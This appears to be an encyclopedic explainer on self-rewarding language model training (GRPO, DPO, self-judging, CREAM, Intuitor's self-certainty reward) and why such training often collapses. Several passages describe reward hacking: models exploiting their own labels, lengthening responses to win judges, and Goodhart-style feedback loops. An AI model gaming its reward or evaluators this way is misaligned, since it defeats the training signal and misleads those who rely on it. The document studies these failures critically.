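# Self-rewarding language models and collapse under self-generated reward

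## Language-model training and what makes a reward self-generated

A self-rewarding language model supplies the scores for its own training. In most reinforcement learning, the score for an output comes from elsewhere, such as a person's rating, an answer key, or a program that runs the model's code. A self-rewarding model may instead grade its answers in writing, or earn reward for being certain or for giving the same answer across repeated attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods that need less and less human input, describes gains in mathematics and code from such rewards. It also describes training that improved at first and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels. Explaining both results requires some background on how language models are trained.

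### Policy, reward and the group baseline

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling one token after another produces a response, and the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning calls such a distribution a policy. A reward is a number attached to a response, and training adjusts the weights so that the average reward goes up. The basic tool is the policy gradient:

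$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction to move the weights to make this response more likely. The advantage $A$ sets the size and sign of that move. It is the response's reward minus a baseline, roughly the model's average reward for that prompt, so responses that score above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the estimate, because probabilities sum to one and the gradient term therefore averages to zero over the model's own samples.

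PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard method, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of responses (64 in the paper's main run), a scorer rates them all, and each reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage by comparison with the rest of the group:

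$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy generates eight responses, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

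The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the responses were all right or all wrong. The formula also doesn't depend on where $r_i$ came from, so training optimizes a number computed from the model's own probabilities just as strongly as a mark from an answer key.

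### Preference pairs

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so human feedback often comes as preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these pairs, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. RLHF then trains the policy using the fitted model's scores as the reward.

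Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version from which training started. Each response gets a score for how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does:

$$s(y)=\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

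Training then minimizes the loss $-\log\sigma\left(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\right)$, averaged over the pairs, which shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one.

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. DPO requires a label for which response is preferred but doesn't use the labeller's identity, so it trains the policy in the same way on pairs the policy labelled itself.

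### Entropy and the penalty for drifting

The entropy of a distribution, $H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how spread out it is. Using natural logs, it is about 0.69 for two equally likely options and about 0.06 when the odds are 99 to 1. In language models, token entropy measures the spread over possible next tokens at each step of writing, while answer entropy measures the spread of final answers across many sampled responses to the same question. A model that phrases its reasoning in many ways but always arrives at "42" has high token entropy and zero answer entropy. Neither quantity is a probability of being correct, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading token entropy or the likelihood of a whole response that way.

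The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight where $q$ has little. RLHF and GRPO use it as a penalty by training the policy to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-reward answer.

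How much variety survives depends on $\beta$. For a fixed reward the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores one point higher, the best policy at $\beta=1$ makes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so a weak penalty lets the policy concentrate almost entirely on whatever scores highest. In an iterative variant of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, which limits the drift within a round but not the total drift across rounds.

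The formula also assumes that the reward $r$ is a fixed function. If the reward depends on the policy, the target changes with every update, and the formula's guarantee no longer holds.

### A test for self-generated rewards

That dependence gives a workable definition. A reward is self-generated if changing the weights of the model in training can change the score for a fixed prompt and response, and external otherwise.

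The distinction matters because a policy trained against an external scorer can increase its reward only by changing its responses. The new responses may be bad ones that the scorer overrates. A self-generated reward can also rise because an update changed the scorer, even if the responses are no better.

A frozen reward model fitted to human ratings is external. This is the standard arrangement; *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats both the reward model and the reference model as fixed while the policy trains. Such a scorer can be badly wrong, and Yang and colleagues note that frozen feedback may cover the policy's outputs poorly once the policy has changed. But its mistakes do not change as the policy trains, so new human ratings can reveal them. The iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* is harder to classify. It retrains the reward model on the policy's latest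 samples, mixed with 10% older data, so the scorer changes with the policy. But the reward model's training labels are ultimately based on whether answers were correct, and the policy has no influence over what counts as correct.

A frozen copy of the model used as a judge also counts as external, because its standards stay fixed as the policy changes. It starts training with all of the policy's blind spots, but the test concerns only whether the judge is fixed, not whether its errors are independent of the policy's. If the trainer replaces the judge with the newest policy after every round, the reward becomes self-generated with a delay.

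In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in the survey by Yang and colleagues, a model proposes problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the solutions. For a given task and program, the interpreter returns the same result whatever the model's weights are, so the reward for solving is external. The model could still drift toward proposing dull or useless tasks, but that is a different problem from drift in the scoring. The system's other reward, for proposing tasks from which the solver can learn, does depend on the current model. The reward for solving would too if the current model also wrote the tests that decide whether a program passes.

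A reward is clearly self-generated when the judge is updated along with the policy. In the scheme that gave self-rewarding language models their name, one model writes several responses, grades them, and trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-graded ones. Because the model uses the same weights for writing and grading, training on these pairs can change how it grades, even without direct training on grading.

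Some rewards depend on both the policy and outside information. VeriFree, another method in the survey, rewards a chain of reasoning by the probability that the policy then assigns to a stored reference answer. The test classifies this reward as self-generated because the score changes with the policy's weights, even though the reference answer stays fixed. The test shows whether a scorer changes with the weights, but not how much outside information constrains it.

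Most self-generated rewards are one of three kinds. In self-judging, the model writes a grade or verdict on its own responses. A certainty reward is higher when the model's probabilities were more concentrated as it wrote the response. An agreement reward goes to responses whose final answer matches the most common answer among the model's samples.

### Why anyone would want one

Self-generated rewards are attractive mostly because they save money and human effort. An answer key makes scoring automatic, but as Yang and colleagues observe, every new task still needs a new answer, test or preference, and these are expensive to produce in expert fields. Longer reasoning also takes people longer to check, and when the work is near the limit of expert ability, the checkers may need a model's help to find the errors.

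Automatic checkers avoid some of this, but they exist only for short-answer mathematics, executable code, constraint puzzles, formal proofs and a few other kinds of task. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no single right answer and usually no rule that could recognize a good one. A self-generated reward needs only computation, and some form of it is available for nearly any prompt. That availability is a real advantage, but it is weak evidence that the reward measures quality accurately.

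### Training on one's own text without a reward

This loop differs from recursive pretraining, in which a model generates text and then continues its ordinary next-token training on that text. Recursive pretraining has no reward, so every sample counts equally, whether good or bad. Researchers usually have recursive pretraining in mind when they write about "model collapse".

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested self-training on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training data is public. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens, starting from an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then trained on them. Average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and reading fell in every setting. The 7B model's average fell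 from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompt length, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to a little over 10 for the larger.

No setting ended above its starting score, though "collapse" is a strong word for a loss of one or two points, and three rounds are not many. Control runs used the same training settings with a billion tokens of real text from a curated corpus. In these runs, the 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, whereas one round of self-generated text lowered the 13B model's average to 64.5. The training settings alone therefore do not explain the decline.

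The policy gradient suggests why nothing improved. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so training on all of them with equal weight produces no average change, only sampling noise. A reward gives some samples more weight than others, and improvement depends on whether it favors the right ones.

One variant in the study comes close to doing this. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model generate three times as much text, sorted it by the model's own perplexity, and trained on one third at a time. The thirds gave averages of 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, against 59.5 without the filter and 59.9 before any training. The best third therefore only matched the model's starting score, and these were single runs that differed by a few tenths of a point. They conclude that successful self-improvement elsewhere probably owes its gains to human-designed pipelines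 that bring in intelligence from outside. They may well be right, but their experiment has no reward and no task prompts, so it can rule out naive recursion but is only weak evidence for their explanation of gains elsewhere.

### Older versions of the loop

Training a model on its own guesses is much older than language models. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, traces the practice, called self-training, to work by Scudder in 1965. A classifier learns from a few labelled examples, predicts labels for a large unlabelled set, and trains again using those predictions as if they were true labels. The predictions have been called pseudo-labels since a 2013 paper by Lee. The motive, then as now, was that labels were expensive and raw data was cheap. Self-training often works. In Takahashi's analysis of linear classifiers, it performs nearly as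 well as training on true labels when the classes are about equal in size, but much worse when one class is much larger than the other.

The characteristic failure has a name as well, confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network makes a mistake, trains on it, grows more confident in it, and then resists correction. They measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose steeply during training. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling left an error rate of 11.4%. With 500 it left 52.4%. Networks that learned from the labelled images alone had error rates of 19.3% and 43.6%, so the pseudo-labels seem to have helped when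 true labels were plentiful and hurt when they were scarce. (The comparison is loose, because the labels-only networks had extra regularization and faced a different set of images.)

Two changes greatly reduced the error in the 500-label case. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence, cut the error to 32.1%. Adding to mixup a rule that every batch of 100 images must contain at least 16 with true labels, where random sampling would have supplied about one, brought it down to 13.7%. The plain method already included a term to stop the network from putting every image into the same class, which would have made it easy for its predictions to match the labels it generated.

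A more general warning came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of ways learning systems might go wrong by accident. Among the causes of reward hacking, meaning high reward earned in ways the designer did not intend, it lists objectives with a component that can reinforce itself. Its example is an advertising system that prints popular ads in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which count as popularity, so an ad that enjoyed a brief burst of attention ends up permanently on top. Clicks, which were meant to measure how useful people found the ads, eventually reflect mostly type size. The paper classes this as a special case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One defence it proposes is to train the reward function in advance and then fix it, so that the learner cannot influence it. The paper acknowledges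 the drawback that a fixed reward function can no longer learn, which may create other weaknesses.

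## The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had the model grade its own responses, so that the reward could change with every round of training instead of being fixed in advance. They argued that a frozen reward model is limited by the human preference data used to train it, and that this would hold back any model meant to surpass people.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" appeared in January 2024, and later work copied its method. Its results now matter mostly as a starting point, because other groups have since run its self-rewarding training loop for more rounds and on other models, and the gains often faded.

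### How one round works

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Before any self-grading, they fine-tuned it on two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. The first set held 3,200 human-written prompts and responses, all top-ranked opening turns in English.

The second set held 1,630 examples of grading. In Open Assistant, people ranked several responses to the same prompt but gave no scores or reasons, so Yuan and colleagues had a model fine-tuned on the instruction data write both. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. They also threw out some of the many examples with a score of 4 to make the scores less lopsided.

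Fine-tuning on both sets gave a model they call M1. The self-rewarding loop then runs as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model samples four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every response out of five, three times over, and the average becomes the response's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. A prompt whose responses all score the same yields no pair.
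5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts again at step 2.

Under the grading prompt, the model awards a response one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and writes a short justification before giving the total. With this prompt, the model fine-tuned only on instructions ranked pairs of responses in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% with an older prompt, in which it chose one of five described levels of quality.

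M1 grades all the responses used to train M2, and M2 grades those used to train M3, so the reward is self-generated with a delay of one round. DPO uses the grades only to determine which response in a pair is preferred. If the judge raised all its grades equally, the pairs would therefore stay the same until scores reached the maximum of five and tied. Grade inflation does cause damage in other set-ups, which a later section describes.

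After the seed stage, the model gets no more examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judgment can still improve, because grading to a written standard is a form of instruction following.

Two side experiments show that the loop depended on the grading examples and the rejected responses. Without the grading examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. That left only 541 usable pairs for the first round and 429 for the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run, and the resulting models performed far worse than those from the main run. The other experiment dropped the rejected responses and fine-tuned on 11,254 responses with a perfect grade. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the instruction-only baseline and lost 30%. The model in the main run seems to have learned from the contrast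 between good and bad responses, not from the top-graded responses alone.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts. Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the model's grades ranked two responses in the same order as humans did. GSM8K, shown in the last column below, is a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key.

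| Model | Trained on | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | seed data | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| M2 | pairs graded by M1 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| M3 | pairs graded by M2 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, which put M3 above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard of the time. In direct comparisons, M3 beat M2 on 47.7% of prompts, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that each iteration's lead over the baseline was larger than the previous iteration's.

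The judge improved too, which was more surprising because a judge trained by accident could just as easily have got worse. But the improvement was small. The instruction-only model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding grading examples filtered using human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 more. When the judge gave a response full marks, people also ranked it highest 41.5% of the time before self-rewarding, 44.3% after the first round and 43.2% after the second.

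Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but only two of them, the steps to M2 and M3, used self-generated reward. M1 came from ordinary fine-tuning on seed data. Partly for this reason, they call the results preliminary, and they expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

M3's responses are 2.3 times as long as M1's, which is a problem because judges, human or model, tend to rate longer responses higher. If M1 preferred long responses, DPO would have taught M2 to write them, and GPT-4 might then have rewarded the length as well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that a language model used as the final evaluator could share the biases of the model that gave the grades. They report no win rate that corrects for length.

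Mathematics improved little. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 between M1 and M3, while the score for writing, humanities and similar categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. AlpacaEval showed no improvement on mathematics and logic. Accuracy fell on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it went from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, which contain little reasoning, and note that their method of scoring the multiple-choice tests has little to do with what the training optimizes. Both explanations are reasonable, but results on the benchmarks with answer keys mostly stayed flat or fell, while the overall score on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judges, doubled.

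The experiment also relied more on people and other models than its name suggests. People wrote the seed responses and ranked the responses behind the grading examples. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data. Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of DPO. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each new checkpoint's responses to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous one. The model being trained supplied every preference label in the two DPO rounds, but this outside judge could end a round before bad labels did much harm, and the paper reports no run without that safeguard.

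### Longer responses and a judge for the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses two of these problems, the untrained judge and the growing length. The model still writes responses and judges them, but it also acts as a "meta-judge", comparing its own judgments and picking better and worse ones. These judgments form additional preference pairs, so DPO now trains the model's judging directly. A separate length-control technique keeps the responses from growing without limit.

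Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method outperformed both plain self-rewarding and a strong baseline that relies heavily on human feedback. The judge's verdicts also correlated better with those of people and GPT-4. That correlation is the most important evidence here, because the meta-judge has the same weights as the judge and may make the same errors. The reward still comes from the same model, so if the model mistakes confident prose for careful reasoning, it can repeat that mistake when it assesses its own verdicts.

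Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of plain self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They tracked both the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate and a version statistically corrected for length. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The corrected one rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0% by the third, while the average length grew from 1,549 to 2,871. On this model, nearly all of the apparent gain after three rounds came from writing more. This result doesn't show how much of the gain on Llama 2 70B was real, since that is a different and much larger model, but the raw win rates from 2024 deserve some suspicion.

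### Why later rounds stall

The longest run comes from *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), which tested models of about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size were poor graders, and when the reward was their written grade, average performance dropped in the first round. *CREAM* therefore replaced the written grade with the score implicit in DPO, which is how much more likely a response is under the current model than under the initial one. This reward is still self-generated, but it differs from the one Yuan and colleagues used, so the results below test a variant of their scheme.

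The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on five benchmarks with reference answers, covering science, common sense and school mathematics. M1 is again the model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and ended nearly 12 points below its starting point. Most of the fall came after M3, where the first study stopped. The weaker Llama-2 declined immediately, falling from 49.4 at M1 to 40.1 at M3.

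Wang, He and colleagues blame overconfident labels. DPO trains on pairs in which one response is labelled better, regardless of how much better it is. If a model samples two equally good responses, its ranking of them is nearly random, yet DPO gives that ranking as much weight as one between a good response and gibberish. The next model learns from these random rankings, then labels the next batch.

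Their remedy is to ask the previous round's model for a second opinion. Both models rank the same five responses to each prompt, and Kendall's $\tau$ compares the two rankings, running from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The consistency rate $C=(\tau+1)/2$, averaged over all prompts, then sets how firmly to trust the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

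The second term is the DPO loss with winner and loser swapped. At $C=1$ this term is zero and training is ordinary DPO. At $C=0.9$ the total loss is lowest when the model assigns a 90% probability to the winner being the better response, so training stops pushing the two responses apart there. At $C=0.5$ the model learns to rate the two responses equally.

This kept Llama-3 close to its peak through M6, but agreement between successive rounds is a weak test of whether the labels are right, because the two models differ by only one round of training and can easily share a mistake. Accuracy at ranking pairs stayed at or below 70% even with the method. The algorithm also averages $C$ over all prompts, so it softens every label in a round by the same amount, although the argument for softening was about particular pairs that are too close to rank reliably. The reported average at the start was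 0.39, which means the formula gave the swapped pairs more weight than the original ones. Llama-3 improved in that round anyway, and the idea of trusting reliable labels does not really explain why.

How well a model can stabilize itself this way seems to depend on how good it was to begin with. With CREAM, Llama-2 reached 50.5 at M3, about a point above where it started. It reached 59.4 with an external reward model that also had access to the benchmarks' correct answers. On Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better than the external reward.

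*CREAM* also proves that alternating between labelling and training makes the training loss converge. But the loss can go down whether or not the labels are right, because in the labelling step the model picks whichever labels best fit its current preferences.

Zhou and colleagues looked at label quality more directly. A model trained with DPO can rank a pair of responses by its written grades or by the score implicit in its probabilities. If training worked as intended, the two rankings should mostly agree. In three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B, they disagreed on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The written grades also favored the better response only about half the time on RewardBench, a collection of pairs for which the better response is known. Training on such labels is close to training on noise, and the model's length-corrected win rate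 ended where it had started, at 10.7%.

Their fix adds a loss term that trains the two rankings to agree, and runs DPO only on the pairs where they do. The corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds, against 15.9% with an external reward model. Filtering makes sense because each kind of ranking was more accurate on the pairs where both agreed. Training the two to agree is riskier because both could end up with the same errors. That doesn't seem to have happened in these runs. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose from round to round with the extra loss and fell without it. But the runs lasted only three rounds, and plain self-rewarding on Llama-3 had lost very little by M3.

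Noisy labels are one explanation for the stall. In August 2025 Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, offered another, which would apply even if every label were correct. With $s$ again standing for DPO's implicit score, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\bigl[1-\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\bigr]\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

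The second bracket is the difference between the direction that makes the winner more likely and the direction that makes the loser more likely. If the two responses are near-paraphrases, these directions almost cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this bracket is at most the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses, times a constant that depends on the pair.

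Self-rewarding tends to make the chosen and rejected responses more similar, because the same model writes both and its worst samples improve along with its best. Over four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between them, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine, and their representations grew more alike.

The paper calls the outcome a collapse of training, which overstates its own results. Over the same four rounds, the plain method's AlpacaEval win rate kept climbing, from 11.0% to 19.7%, although its scores on two other benchmarks peaked in the third round. (GPT-4o was the evaluator here, so these win rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) A vanishing gradient also can't explain the damage in the *CREAM* experiments. It would leave the model unchanged, but Llama-3 lost 12 points, so the training signal must have been wrong. The two problems may well make each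 other worse, though. As a model's responses become more alike, they become harder to rank, and chance determines more of the labels.

To keep the chosen and rejected responses in each pair distinct, Wang, Wang and colleagues use the initial model's worst response as the rejected one whenever it scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary model one step ahead and use its responses as the chosen ones if they score higher. Two rounds of this method used about as much computing as four plain rounds and reached a win rate of 29.4%. Most of the benefit came from using the initial model's responses as the rejected ones, since four rounds of that without the temporary model reached 29.1%.

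The current model still does all the grading in this scheme, and better pairs did not make up for a weak judge. Replacing the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model, made little difference at 6 billion parameters but improved both the plain and the modified method at 13 billion. Plain self-rewarding also helped larger policies more, raising the win rate from 2.9% to 3.4% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, from 6.0% to 19.7% at 8 billion and from 12.8% to 32.9% at 70 billion. The modified method added less than a point at 70 billion. This is somewhat reassuring about the original result, which also came from a 70-billion-parameter model, but these figures come from the best round of each run and are little evidence of what would happen in a long one.

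### Grading one step at a time

Mathematics needed a different kind of judge because a long solution can go wrong at one line, and a single score out of five for the whole solution doesn't locate the error. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also report that such scores don't agree very well with human judgment. They found that models were better at choosing between two candidates than at assigning scores, so they built the loop around comparisons of single steps.

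At each point in a solution, the model proposes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The candidates that win the most and the fewest comparisons become a preference pair. The model adds the winner to the solution and repeats the process until the solution is finished. If all six tie, the model goes back one step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, in which both steps follow the same problem and the same earlier steps.

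Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of math models, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. With step-wise judging, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 55.7% after three rounds, and the 72-billion-parameter model rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With plain self-rewarding, the smaller model rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, dipping along the way, while the larger one rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and then fell to 55.8%, below its starting point.

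The averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because two of the six benchmarks are short competition papers on which one problem is worth 2.5 or 3.3 points. Eight more correct answers on those two papers account for about four-fifths of the 72-billion-parameter model's average gain. The same model improved by about one point each on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The smaller model's rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH is better evidence that it learned something from the step-wise judge.

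Much of that judge's skill came from other models. To make the seed data, Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps labeled right or wrong, and used it to find good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, then compared the steps and wrote explanations. The roughly 4,200 grading examples included only pairs on which both models agreed. o1 also split nearly 29,000 worked solutions into steps. Supervised fine-tuning on the grading examples and split solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 36.1% to 51.3%. This gain of 15.2 points was more than three times what the later self-rewarding rounds added.

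## The model's certainty as the reward

Small models were poor at writing grades, and grading takes extra computation. A certainty reward avoids grading by using the next-token probabilities the model already calculates as it writes. The reward is larger when the model is more certain of its choices. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on this reward alone, a method they named Intuitor.

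### Self-certainty and entropy

Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token distribution lies from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely. It is an average over all the tokens of the response:

$$\text{SC}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\text{KL}\left(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the divergence at one step is

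$$\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\log\frac{1/|V|}{p(v)}$$

If the vocabulary has only four tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the likely token contributes $\log(0.25/0.7)\approx-1.03$ and each unlikely one contributes $\log(0.25/0.1)\approx0.92$. The average of the four is about 0.43 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The table compares this case with others.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
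|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 5.52 | 0.003 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 3.57 | 0.70 |

Entropy can't fall below zero, and it is already close to zero when the model is 97% certain. Self-certainty has no upper limit, because $-\log p(v)$ keeps growing as the probability of an unlikely token approaches zero.

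Self-certainty also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives the unlikely ones. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so the unlikely ones hardly count. The last row shows how much the two measures can differ. The model there is evenly split between two tokens, yet it has higher self-certainty than a model that gives one token 97% probability.

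Averaging over tokens also matters because the total log-probability of a response falls with every extra token, so a reward based on the total favors short responses. When Zhao and colleagues used the total, responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell.

### Why certainty might track correctness

Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that language models are less certain on unfamiliar or difficult questions. But GRPO compares responses only with others to the same question, so the reward works only if the model tends to be more certain of right answers than of wrong ones within that group. Earlier work, partly by the same researchers, provides more relevant evidence because it found that self-certainty helped to pick the best of many candidate answers.

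Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, examined which parts of a response carry this information. Certainty near the end of a response correlated with accuracy much more strongly than certainty near the beginning. Surprisingly, certainty on the tokens of the final answer correlated only weakly, possibly because the model's reasoning has already settled the answer, right or wrong, by the time the model writes it.

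According to Yang and colleagues, entropy rewards are informative only if the starting model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the given questions. Checking either condition requires reference answers, which these methods are supposed to do without.

### Training on self-certainty

Intuitor changes only the reward in GRPO. For each problem, the policy generates seven responses, and GRPO compares their self-certainty scores within the group. Unlike right-or-wrong rewards, these scores almost never tie, so almost every problem changes the model, even if all seven responses are wrong. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, tiny differences in certainty can produce advantages as large as big differences do.

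Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They compared Intuitor with two versions of GRPO, one using reference answers and the other using a majority-vote reward, which the next section covers. MATH500 is a set of 500 held-out problems. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict the output of a short program.

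| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO, majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On MATH500, Intuitor achieved about three-quarters of the gain from reference answers, solving 12 fewer problems. None of these models trained on code, and only Intuitor improved on LiveCodeBench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor transfers better because it rewards the whole response instead of just the final answer. Its models often reasoned in plain language before writing a program, while the GRPO models usually went straight to code.

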